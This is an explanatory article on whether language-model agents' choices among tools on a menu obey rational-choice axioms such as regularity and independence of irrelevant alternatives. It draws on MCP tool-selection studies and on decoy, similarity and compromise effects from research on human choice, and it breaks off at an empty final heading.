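# Menu effects and rational-choice axioms when language models choose among tools

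## How a language model picks a tool, and what the axioms of choice require

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model can take actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or sending an email. It does this by calling tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs on the model's behalf. At each step the model has a list of available tools, its menu, and it calls one of them or none. Economists and psychologists who study how people choose from menus have worked out axioms of choice, which are conditions that a set of choices must meet before anyone can infer a stable preference from it. For tools, the practical question is whether a model that calls weather service A twice as often as weather service B, when the menu holds only those two, still does so when a third service is added. A ratio that stays the same would be worth estimating as a measure of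 the model's preference for A over B, whereas one that changes would depend partly on what else is on the menu.

### From request to call

A developer who wants a model to use tools sends it the user's request and a definition of each tool. The definition contains a name (such as `get_weather`), a plain-language description, and a parameter schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts (for `get_weather`, a single piece of text called `location`). Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) point out in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that the model sees only the name of the server that offers the tool and the tool's name, description and schema, not its code. Two tools that run identical code can therefore look quite different to the model.

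The model receives the tool definitions as text. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts them into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for its Claude models, which starts with a line about the available tools, followed by formatting rules, all the definitions, and the developer's own instructions. The whole list is a single passage of input, and nothing in this arrangement rates each tool separately, so the wording of tool C can in principle affect how likely the model is to call tool A.

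The model then generates output one token at a time, where tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. A tool call is output in a fixed format, with the tool's name followed by its arguments. For "What is the weather in Paris?", the model outputs the tool name `get_weather` and the location Paris. The developer's application runs the function and sends back the result, say 15 degrees, and the model writes its answer in a second pass.

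The model can also answer directly or ask the user for a missing detail, and this no-call option is on the menu by default. OpenAI lets developers remove it by requiring a call. A clean study of choice also needs at most one call per turn, which a separate setting ensures by forbidding parallel calls. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests that force a call, so researchers can't remove the no-call option for them. Claude models that do accept forced calls skip the reasoning they might otherwise produce before the call, so forced and free choices may not follow the same pattern. Missing details also make choices harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that, given only "What's the weather?", some models will ask for the place while others may fill in New York.

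Many menus now come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024 and donated it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation a year later. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers at that time. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that connects to servers. The client requests each server's list of tools and gives the model their definitions. When the model names a tool, the client sends the name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool.

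One application can connect to many servers that were developed without coordination, so overlapping tools are common. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes two servers that each offer a tool named `search`, and advises clients to add a prefix. In a collection of records on 367,174 MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 169 distinct records of tools named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them. Menus also differ between users, because a server may list only the tools that a user's credentials permit. The order of the list should hardly vary, because the specification calls for servers to return tools in the same order each time so that applications can store and reuse the list. If order affects the model's choice, it would then favour the same tool each time.

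### Errors and preferences

Suppose a user wants to email a colleague, and the menu contains an email tool, a calendar and a calculator. Only the email tool is right for the task. If adding a translation tool makes the model call the email tool less often, the model has become worse at the task, and accuracy is the natural measure.

Now suppose the menu holds three email tools, any of which can send the message. Any choice is correct, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. If the model calls one of them 80 percent of the time, we can call that a preference, meaning only that the model picks this tool more often than the others when all would work, with no claim about what it wants. Li and colleagues build their comparisons this way so that a shift in selection "reflects preference rather than feasibility".

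Whether tools are equivalent depends on the request as well as the tools. Suppose two email tools are identical except that one has a CC field. For a message with no one to copy in, they are equivalent, and the model's choice between them reveals a preference. If the user asks to copy in a manager, only the tool with the CC field is right, and the model's choice is either correct or an error.

The axioms apply to both kinds of menu, but they matter most when the tools are equivalent. If only one tool is right, an evaluator can judge the model's choice by whether the job got done. That standard can't separate equivalent tools, so the evaluator can only test whether the model's choices are consistent with each other.

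### Counting choices

A language model usually samples its output, so the same request can produce different calls on different runs. Researchers therefore study P(i | S), the probability that the model calls tool i when the menu is S. They estimate it by repeating the request n times and taking the share of runs in which the model calls i. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is P(i | S). For a tool called about half the time, this is 5 percentage points after 100 runs and 2.5 after 400.

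A tool's share of the choices might also depend on its position in the list. Researchers usually control for this by rotating the list, as Li and colleagues do. With three tools, they run ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each tool appears once in each position. Rotation leaves one imbalance, since A still comes before B in two of the three lists. Running all six orders removes it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) do this for three-option menus in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a study of a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of a tool call.

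Repeats also help correct for noise when comparing menus. Two estimates of the same probability will differ by chance, so the gap between two menus will look larger than zero even when the menu makes no difference. Rajput and colleagues therefore measure each menu twice and subtract an estimate of the noise. Let d be the change in the log-odds between two options from one menu to the other, and let r₁ and r₂ be the differences between the repeats of each menu. If the noise is independent from run to run, d² − (r₁² + r₂²)/2 averages to the square of the true change in log-odds, which is zero when the menu has no effect.

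An analyst also has to decide how to count runs in which the model calls no tool. Li and colleagues drop them, which does little harm in their data because such runs make up at most 1.3 percent of trials. When they are more common, dropping them can hide an increase in how often the model picks a tool. Suppose that out of 100 runs the model calls A 30 times, B 30 times and nothing 40 times, and that after tool C joins the menu the counts are 40 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for nothing. A's share of all runs has risen from 30 to 40 percent, but its share of runs with a call has fallen from 50 to 44 percent. It is safer to treat calling nothing as an option on every menu.

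### The axioms, on one weather request

In this example, a user asks "What is the weather in Paris?" and the model can choose among three equivalent tools: `get_weather` (A), `current_conditions` (B) and `weather_lookup` (C). The figures that follow are invented.

The simplest case is a model that always makes the same call from the same menu. Write c(S) for the tool it calls from S. *Contraction consistency* for single choices is the condition that removing tools the model didn't call leaves its choice alone:

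If T is part of S and c(S) is in T, then c(T) = c(S).

A model violates this axiom if it calls A when offered {A, B} but B when offered {A, B, C}. It calls C in neither case, yet adding C reverses its choice between A and B.

When choices vary from run to run, the corresponding condition is *regularity*, by which adding a tool never raises the probability of one already there:

P(i | S) ≤ P(i | T) whenever T is part of S and i is in T.

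If B gets 33 percent of calls against A alone, and 45 percent once C joins, the data breach regularity. (At 100 runs per menu that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. At 400 it is about 3.4, which is hard to put down to luck.)

*Luce's choice axiom* is much more demanding. In the form that matters here, each tool has a positive strength v, the same in every menu, and its probability is its share of the total strength:

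P(i | S) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all j in S).

Give A, B and C strengths of 6, 3 and 1. With all three on the menu they get 60, 30 and 10 percent. With only A and B the split is 67 to 33. Either way A gets twice as many calls as B, and this fixed ratio is *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA):

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | {i, j}) / P(j | {i, j}) for every S that contains both.

Some economists also use the name IIA for contraction consistency, but here it always means the axiom about odds. Rajput and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are the classic problem for this axiom, because it implies that adding an exact copy of B takes calls away from A too.

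Other conditions apply only to menus of two tools, where p(A, B) is the probability that the model calls A when the menu is {A, B}. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, then so is p(A, C). *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires, in the same case, that p(A, C) be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. A model that calls A over B 70 percent of the time, B over C 70 percent and A over C 60 percent satisfies the weak form but violates the strong one.

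The last condition is *random utility*. Each tool has a utility that varies from run to run, and on any run the model calls the tool whose utility is highest:

P(i | S) = the probability that U_i is greater than U_j for every other j in S.

The utilities may be correlated in any way, provided their joint distribution doesn't depend on the menu. With finitely many tools and no ties, this is the same as drawing a complete ranking of the tools at random on each run, from the same distribution for every menu, and calling the available tool that ranks highest.

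The table gives the share of calls, in percent, for six invented models.

| Pattern | A–B | B–C | A–C | A–B–C together | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 67–33 | 75–25 | 86–14 | 60–30–10 | nothing |
| C near-duplicates B | 60–40 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 60–20–20 | IIA |
| C lifts B | 67–33 | 75–25 | 86–14 | 50–45–5 | IIA, regularity, random utility |
| Weak lead of A over C | 70–30 | 70–30 | 60–40 | 50–30–20 | IIA, strong transitivity |
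| Mild cycle | 67–33 | 67–33 | 33–67 | 33–33–33 | IIA, weak and strong transitivity |
| Steep cycle | 90–10 | 90–10 | 10–90 | any | all of them |

### Which axioms imply which

As long as every tool has some chance of being called, IIA and Luce's axiom are equivalent. Luce's axiom implies IIA because the menu's total strength cancels out of the ratio of two tools' probabilities, so their odds are the same in every menu that contains both. Conversely, if IIA holds, each tool's probability in the largest menu can serve as its strength, and the fixed odds then determine the probabilities in every smaller menu.

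Luce's axiom implies every other condition on the list. A new tool adds to the total strength, so every existing tool's share falls, as regularity requires. In pairwise choices, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C (2 × 3 = 6 in the example), which implies strong transitivity. The axiom is also a special case of random utility, in which each tool's utility is the logarithm of its strength plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution. For menus of two, it is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for fitting pairwise data.

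Random utility implies regularity, because a tool that ranks first among three also ranks first in any pair that includes it. With three tools, regularity also implies random utility, so checking regularity is enough to test both. With four or more tools, regularity no longer implies random utility.

Random utility doesn't guarantee transitivity. Suppose the urn holds three rankings in equal numbers: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A beats B in two runs out of three, B beats C in two out of three, and C beats A in two out of three. This is the mild cycle in the table, and it arises even though every run follows a consistent ranking. Random utility can't produce the steep cycle, though. There, each tool loses one of its pairings 90 to 10, so regularity caps each tool's share at 10 percent when all three are on the menu. The shares would then total at most 30 percent,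 so the model must violate regularity whatever it does with the full menu.

These distinctions disappear if the model always calls the same tool from a given menu. Regularity then becomes contraction consistency, which requires that a tool called from one menu also be called from any smaller menu containing it. If this holds for all menus, the model's choices must follow a transitive ranking. Suppose the model calls A over B and B over C. From the menu of all three, it can't call B, because it would then have to call B over A, and it can't call C, because it would then have to call C over B. So it calls A, and must therefore call A over C.

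Li and colleagues run each request once per arrangement of the tools, so their shares are averages over 50 requests for each task. Such averages can violate IIA even when the choices on each request obey it. Suppose that A, B and C have strengths 9, 1 and 10 on half the requests, and 1, 9 and almost nothing on the other half. With only A and B available, each averages 50 percent. Adding C changes the averages to 27.5 percent for A and 47.5 percent for B, although the odds between A and B don't change on any request. Averaging over list orders can also make IIA appear to fail. A violation of regularity is harder to attribute to averaging, because if a tool's share falls or stays level on every request, its average share can't rise.

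A fall in accuracy also doesn't violate any of these axioms by itself. If the right tool has a strength of 98 and each distractor (a tool that doesn't serve the request) has a strength of 2, Luce's formula gives the right tool 98 percent of calls against one distractor and 50 percent against 49. The odds between any two tools stay the same. To show that the menu changes how tools compare, a researcher has to find either a change in those odds or a tool whose share rises when the menu grows.

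## The view that each tool has a score that does not depend on the list

In the simplest account of tool choice, each tool has a fixed score for a given request, and the model calls the tool whose score plus random noise is highest. Adding a tool to the menu can reduce how often the model calls the existing tools, but it can't change the odds of the model choosing one existing tool over another.

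Economists have used this model for half a century. In *Logit*, Train (2003) splits the utility of each option into a part the researcher can specify and a part treated as random. If the random parts are independent Gumbel noise, the model is the conditional logit, which is Luce's formula with each strength written as the exponential of a utility. Train recounts that Luce derived the formula from IIA in 1959 and that Daniel McFadden later proved that the formula implies independent Gumbel noise.

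### The case for fixed scores

Assuming fixed scores greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to describe a model's choices. Ten tools can form 1,013 different menus of two or more, and describing the choices from all of them without a theory takes 4,097 separate probabilities. With fixed scores, nine numbers are enough, because only the differences between the ten scores matter.

That economy depends on a bold assumption, which Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) call "a strong promise" in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Under this assumption, the odds of A over B and of B over C determine the odds of A over C, even if nobody has compared A and C directly. The researchers tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beats the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7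 percent of the decisive votes between them, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3 percent. Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, so fixed scores can rank options well even when the odds they imply are somewhat wrong.

Fixed scores also yield predictions for menus that nobody has observed. McFadden describes the best-known case in Access Magazine. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, his team surveyed travellers about their existing trips, fitted a logit model, and predicted that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden says his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. A model with fixed scores would tend to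 make the second mistake if the trains drew their passengers mainly from the buses.

To predict choices that involve a new option, an analyst needs a score for it before anyone has chosen it. The usual solution is to build the score from features:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the option, and each β is the weight on that feature implied by the chooser's behaviour. Several groups have estimated these weights for language models that shop or book. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) fitted a conditional logit to three shopping agents. Their coefficients for a product's rating range from 4.9 to 8.3, so a rating 0.1 higher multiplies the odds of purchase by 1.6 to 2.3. *PriceBench* (2026) fits a logit to hypothetical bookings and models the effect of price in three ways: a constant effect per dollar, an effect per dollar that shrinks as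 prices rise, and an effect with no fixed shape.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) divides a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to estimate how much a model would pay for the feature. Such ratios are also easier to compare across data sets. *logitr* (2022), a guide to software for choice models, explains that the size of raw coefficients depends on the amount of noise in the choices, and that this effect cancels out of a ratio. Tools often have no price, but an analyst could divide by the coefficient of list position instead, to estimate how many places up the list a better description is worth.

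### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues apply this approach to tools. They gave five models the same five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, creating an issue (a bug report or to-do item on the code-hosting site GitHub), placing an order, and creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a codebase). The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They switched reasoning off where possible and otherwise set it to its minimum, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before calling a tool.

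Each menu had two, three or five equivalent tools that differed in only one field: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema. Each field had two versions. For names and schemas, one version was more common among real MCP tools, as with `send_email` and `send_gmail`. For descriptions, one version explained the tool's inputs while the other only stated what the tool does. One or two tools in a menu of three had the more common (or fuller) version, as did two or three tools in a menu of five. Including rotations of the list order, there were 400 trials with two tools, 1,200 with three and 4,000 with five for each task and model.

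They then fitted a conditional logit to the choices, separately for each field, task, model and menu size:

P(the model calls the tool in position i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / (sum of exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ) over all positions j)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position i has the common or fuller version of the field and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the advantage of that version, and γᵢ is the advantage of position i over last place. Everything the tools share cancels out of the fraction.

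Suppose β is 1.5 and order makes no difference. The favoured tool then has a strength of e^1.5, or about 4.48, and every other tool has a strength of 1. If the menu contains the favoured tool and one other, the model should call the favoured tool in 4.48/5.48 of runs, or 82 percent. With two others, its share should be 4.48/6.48, or 69 percent. β is the same in both cases, and the share falls only because the second menu has one more tool.

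If being first in a menu of two is worth 2.5 on the same scale, the favoured tool gets 98 percent of calls when it comes first and 27 percent when second, an average of 63 percent instead of 82. This is why Li and colleagues estimate β and γ together. Under a score-plus-position model, order should matter most when the scores are close. The investment choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fit this pattern. Position decided none of 1,260 comparisons in which one option was plainly better, but 42 percent of those designed to be evenly matched.

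Of the four fields, the parameter schema had the largest and most consistent effect. In menus of three, Li and colleagues obtained 28 finite estimates of this effect. The 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero for 23 of them, and 22 of those were positive. Among the coefficients whose intervals excluded zero, the median size was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. Models mostly preferred tools with separate inputs to tools that packed the same inputs into a single object. For creating an issue, they called a tool with separate inputs in at least 93.3 percent of trials.

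Models were also more likely to choose tools with fuller descriptions. In menus of three, 21 of the 30 description coefficients had intervals that excluded zero, all of them positive. Tool names rarely mattered, with only 6 clear effects out of 29. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their tool or server names, all five models called the one listed first in 92 to 100 percent of trials.

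Renaming an email tool's `to` input as `recipient_id` cut the tool's share to between 1 and 10 percent in menus of two, across all five models. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an identification number, while the user has supplied an email address. Renaming the input `receiver` left the share between 35 and 51 percent, even though that word never appears in the requests. When Li and colleagues gave the corresponding inputs of both tools the same written explanations, the share of the tool with the ordinary input name fell from 90 percent or more to between 50 and 60. This is good evidence for scores built from features, because one ambiguous name produced a large gap in choices and explaining the inputs nearly closed it.

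The user's request can completely outweigh the order of the list. In one comparison, two email tools differed only in that one had an optional CC field. When the request didn't mention copying anyone in, models called the tool with the field in 45 to 63 percent of trials and mostly took whichever tool came first. When it did, all five models called the tool with the CC field in every valid trial, even when it came second. A fixed-score model can fit this result by giving the CC field a very large weight on such requests. But even on these requests, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek called the tool with the CC field in only 53 to 67 percent of trials when it also used the bad input name `recipient_id`. Otherwise they chose a tool that couldn't copy anyone in.

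Scores also depend on how the user phrases the request. In the pull request tasks, some messages gave the owner and repository separately, and others gave them as a single path. The advantage of a schema with separate inputs was smaller for every model when the message gave a path, and for Qwen the coefficient fell from 6.05 to −1.01. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* argues that a plain logit suffices for a single language model because it is one decision-maker, not a population with varied tastes. That is reasonable when one request is repeated many times, but a single model's preferences can vary across requests much as tastes vary across a population.

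### Do the coefficients stay constant?

None of these coefficients shows that IIA holds. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics package, the conditional logit has the property because it treats the noise as independent across options. Software will therefore return a β whether or not the odds stay the same. In *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, McFadden and Hausman (1984) complained that IIA had remained "basically a maintained assumption" in applied work. One of their tests fits the model once on all the options and once on a subset. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

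Li and colleagues don't run such a test, but they estimate the same coefficients for menus of two, three and five email tools. If each tool's score is fixed, each coefficient should be about the same at every menu size.

Many of the estimates, however, are unusable because of separation. Suppose a model calls the favoured tool in all 100 runs. The estimated odds are 100 to 0, and no finite coefficient fits them. Software may still return a number, but it may be arbitrary. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that different programs can give very different estimates from the same separated data. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!*, explain that estimates also tend to be too large when the data are nearly separated. They recommend Firth's correction, which in the simplest cases amounts to adding half an observation to each count. In the example,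 the odds become 100.5 to 0.5 and the coefficient 5.3. They assume that separation arises by chance in sampling, but a language model might really make the same call every time.

Order can also hide a preference. When two email tools differed only in server name or description, Claude called the first one every time, so its coefficients for server name and description are both exactly zero. Claude might prefer one description too weakly to overcome the effect of position, and that preference would not show up in these data.

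The table below therefore includes a field's estimates only if their 95 percent intervals exclude zero at both three and five tools. No field meets this condition for Qwen.

| Model | Field | 2 tools | 3 tools | 5 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Server name | – | 2.39 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Tool name | 1.08 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Description | – | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Schema | – | 4.13 | 5.17 |
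| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Schema | – | 4.56 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Server name | – | 1.54 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Tool name | – | 1.62 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Description | 1.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Schema | – | 7.88 | 6.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Description | – | 2.49 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Schema | – | 3.03 | 3.71 |

The coefficients show no consistent direction of change between three tools and five: seven fall and four rise. The largest proportional change is in DeepSeek's description coefficient, which falls from 2.49 to 0.59, making the odds in favour of a fuller description nearly seven times smaller in the longer menu. Even this change could be noise, because the two intervals excluding zero implies only that the gap is at least 1.5 standard errors. This evidence alone gives little reason to doubt that each tool has a fixed score.

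In an appendix, Li and colleagues separate the menus by how many tools have the fuller description, and the results are a problem for the view that scores are fixed. If scores were fixed, β should be the same whether one tool in three or two in three had the fuller description. An asterisk marks estimates whose intervals include zero.

| Tools with the fuller description | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
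|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.22* | 1.59 | 5.97* |
| 1 of 3 | 2.17 | 3.50 | 3.86 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.35* | −1.83 | 0.00* |
| 2 of 5 | 1.15 | 2.12 | 1.43 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.06* | −0.55 | −0.37* |

For all three models, a fuller description helps when few tools have one and does little or nothing when most do, though Claude's description coefficients are never clearly different from zero. For Gemini, the preference reverses. In menus where one of the three tools has a fuller description, the coefficient is 3.50. Leaving order aside, this predicts that when two tools have fuller descriptions, they should together get 98.5 percent of calls. The coefficient for those menus is −1.83, which implies 24 percent. The combined figure of 0.55 in the first table averages these opposite preferences, so it does not describe Gemini's choices in either kind of menu.

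A change in the amount of noise can't explain this, because noise rescales a coefficient without changing its sign. Averaging over requests could flip the sign even if the scores on each request never changed. Suppose that Gemini always chose a tool with a fuller description on half the requests and one with a brief description on the other half. If one of the three tools had a fuller description, it would get 50 percent of calls and the other two 25 percent each, which gives a β of 0.69. If two had fuller descriptions, β would be −0.69. But if order plays no role, averaging can lower β by at most 1.39 from the first menu to the second, and Gemini's falls by 5.33. Strong order effects could raise that limit, so the email coefficients don't quite rule out fixed scores.

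Gemini's raw choices in the issue-creation task are easier to interpret. When one of the three tools had a fuller description, Gemini called that tool in 93.3 percent of trials. When two had fuller descriptions, it called one of those two in 84.0 percent. This fall can't happen if each tool's score is fixed. Replacing a brief description with a fuller one moves a tool from the brief group to the fuller group, so the fuller group's combined share has to rise on every request, and therefore on average. Order effects can't explain the fall either, as long as positions are balanced, and no random-utility model allows it. The drop is about 2.6 standard errors, with some 150 trials for each kind of menu. That would be convincing for a comparison chosen in advance, but this one was picked out of twenty pairings of model and field in this task because it is odd. The similar pattern in the email task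 makes chance a less likely explanation.

The view fits the results for schemas best. GPT's coefficient for the email schema is between 4.04 and 5.60 in all four kinds of menu with three or five tools. For a menu of five tools, two of them with common schemas, the lowest of these coefficients predicts that those two get a combined 97 percent of calls, while the menu's own coefficient predicts 99 percent. That is close enough for a developer who wants to know which tool the model will call. But it only weakly supports IIA, because when a preference is this strong, even a large change in the odds hardly changes the share. Descriptions have weaker effects, so the menu can change the shares more, and the coefficients for descriptions vary with the number of other tools that are equally well described.

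## The view that a tool's appeal depends on what it is listed with

If a fuller description helps a tool only when few of the other tools have one, any score for that tool's appeal must depend on both the request and the whole menu. Psychologists and economists found this kind of dependence in people long before language models could call tools. The patterns they identified lead to different predictions for tool menus, and some of those predictions are opposites.

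### Duplicates and similar tools

Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. As Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell it in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a music lover is more likely to choose a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony than one of a Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the Beethoven becomes available, by the same orchestra under another conductor, the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that one used to get, and the Debussy becomes the most likely single choice. Transport economists give a similar example, in which a traveller can drive or take a blue bus, and then a red bus is added on the same route.

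Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved. The menu has an email tool, which gets 60 percent of calls, and a chat tool, which gets 40. The user then connects a server with a second email tool almost identical to the first. With fixed scores the strengths are 6, 6 and 4, so the chat tool's share falls to 25 percent, even though a near-duplicate email tool is no reason to choose email more often. Debreu's intuition is that chat should keep about 40 percent while the email tools get about 30 each. With those shares, a developer who ranked the tools by number of calls would put chat first, although the model still chooses email more often than chat.

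Amos Tversky called this the similarity effect: a new option takes its share mainly from the options most like it. He explained it with a theory called *elimination by aspects*. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely, and discards every option that lacks it. This continues until one option is left. For three options, the probability of choosing A is

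P(A | {A, B, C}) = [u(a) + u(ab) × p(A, B) + u(ac) × p(A, C)] / K

Here u(a) is the weight of the aspects that only A has, u(ab) is the weight of those that A and B share but C lacks, and K is the sum of all such weights. Aspects that all three options share are left out because selecting one eliminates no option.

In the email example, the original 60–40 split follows from a weight of 5 for the aspects that only the email tools share, 1 for each email tool's own aspects, and 4 for the chat tool's aspects, because one email tool then has a total weight of 6 against chat's 4. With all three tools on the menu, the weights sum to 11. Chat gets 4/11 of the calls, or 36 percent, and each email tool gets (1 + 5 × ½)/11, or 32 percent. Adding the second email tool therefore lowers the first one's share by 28 percentage points and chat's by only 4. If the email tools were exact copies, with no aspects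 of their own, chat's share would not fall at all.

Adding an exact copy of the email tool leaves the odds of chat against the original email tool at 4 to 6 under fixed scores, but doubles them to 4 to 3 under elimination by aspects. When Rajput and colleagues ran a version of this test with paraphrased labels, the result fell between the two predictions. Both theories satisfy regularity, however, which means that adding a tool cannot raise another tool's share.

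### Inferior and middle options

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) refuted regularity by adding options that almost nobody chose. They quoted Luce's remark that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, each described by two attributes. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was clearly a worse buy than the first beer but not the second, which cost more. In 18 of 24 comparisons, adding a decoy raised the share of students who chose the option that beat it, which is the *attraction effect*. The average gain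 across product categories was 9.2 percentage points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, which Huber and colleagues attribute to students repeating their earlier answers.

A comparable menu of tools might contain three weather services that can all answer a question about Paris:

| Tool | Updates | Places covered |
|---|---|---|
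| A | every minute | 5,000 |
| B | every hour | 200,000 |
| C | every five minutes | 3,000 |

C is worse than A in both respects, but it updates more often than B. If the language model splits its calls evenly between A and B, an attraction effect would mean that adding C raises A's share above 50 percent, which is impossible under any random-utility model.

A decoy with a poor rating may help the target by widening the range of ratings, which makes the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. This explanation is incomplete, because an even worse decoy, such as a beer rated 30, didn't produce a larger effect. The decoy may also help because people compare options in pairs, and the target wins an extra pairing. Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less with more options or attributes, because it is then harder to notice. That is a reason to expect weaker effects from tool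 definitions, which usually differ in wording and inputs as well as in a few numbers.

Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular even when the new option is not inferior to it. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found that brands tend to gain share when they become the middle option, which is called the *compromise effect*. In one experiment, people were about evenly divided between two cameras, but when they could choose among three, they picked the one with middling price and quality more often than either extreme. Simonson argues that people who are unsure which attribute matters more pick the option they can best justify. Consistent with this, both the attraction effect and the compromise effect tended to be stronger in people who expected to explain their choice to others.

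Suppose one search tool returns 5 results in one second and another returns 20 results in ten seconds. Adding a third that returns 100 results in a minute makes the 20-result tool the middle option. The compromise effect predicts that the model will then call the 20-result tool more often relative to the fastest tool. The 20-result tool's share of all calls could still fall, because the new tool may take calls from it too. The compromise effect therefore always violates IIA but need not violate regularity.

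The similarity effect predicts the opposite for this menu, since calls to the slowest tool should mainly replace calls to the 20-result tool. A theory that permits both outcomes explains little unless it specifies in advance when to expect each. Huber and colleagues suggest that a new option always competes with similar options, and that any benefit to them becomes visible only when hardly anyone chooses the new one. Rieskamp and colleagues likewise expect regularity to hold once the obviously deficient options are gone, even if IIA fails. A menu that still lists an outdated version of a tool would be a good place to look for the attraction effect, and one with two equally good email tools would be a good place to look for the similarity effect.

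Recent theory derives part of the attraction effect from limited attention. In one of the rules that Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, propose, each attribute draws a fixed amount of attention between 0 and 1. On each attribute, the worst option gets one point, the next worst two, and so on:

P(x | S) = (sum over attributes of attention × points for x) / (number of attributes × total points per attribute)

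Any remaining probability goes to choosing nothing, which for tools would be the no-call option. If update frequency draws attention of 0.6 and coverage 0.9, the rule gives A 35 percent and B 40 percent when only those two are on the menu. Adding C lowers A to 30 percent and B to 27.5, and C gets 17.5. A overtakes B because, with C on the menu, A gains a point on both attributes and B gains one only on coverage. This reversal happens whenever update frequency draws less attention than coverage but more than half as much.

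This effect is weaker than the one Huber and colleagues measured. A's share falls when C is added, and under this rule no option's share can rise when a menu grows from two options to three. The rule also gives the decoy a 17.5 percent share in this example, whereas the students chose decoys about 2 percent of the time. It can't produce the compromise effect, because the middle option could beat both extremes only if each attribute drew more attention than the other.

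None of these effects explains the odd choices by Gemini that Li and colleagues recorded, in which two tools with fuller descriptions together got fewer calls than one such tool got when it was the only one. If Gemini treated tools with the same kind of description as duplicates, the split between fuller and brief descriptions would stay the same, but it moved towards the brief ones. An example that Huber and colleagues take from Corbin and Marley is a closer match. A woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and doesn't want one that somebody else could also buy. If the shop stocks a duplicate of one hat, she is more likely to buy the other. Gemini's choices would make sense if a description were more appealing when it was unusual on its menu, but this is a guess made after seeing the data.

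### A list that the model reads as a whole

Nothing in a language model's design rules out these effects, because the model reads every definition on the menu before it names a tool.

By contrast, a system that scores each tool separately, from the request and that tool's definition alone, must satisfy IIA if it converts the scores to probabilities with the conditional logit formula. (The formula matters as well as the separate scoring. If the system instead added independent, normally distributed noise to each score and picked the highest total, the odds could change with the menu, although regularity would still hold.)

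Rajput and colleagues tested one local model that scored options separately and another that received the whole list in its prompt. The odds between existing options barely changed in the first model but changed a great deal in the second.

This argument shows only that menu effects are possible. A model that reads the entire list could still learn to give each tool the same score whatever else is listed, and fixed scores would then describe its choices perfectly. The argument also doesn't show how the list would affect the model's choices. The model might score every tool differently depending on the others, or it might consider only a few tools and choose among those as if their scores were fixed.

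Scoring options separately may also make a model less accurate. When Rajput and colleagues replaced a choice from a list of labels with a yes/no question about each label, adding options hardly changed the ratios between the scores. But the highest-scoring label was correct less often, by 8.7 points. Some of that drop may come from the wording, since asking whether a label fits is different from asking which fits best. Still, the drop is some evidence that seeing the alternatives helps a model choose correctly.

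### Menus that carry information

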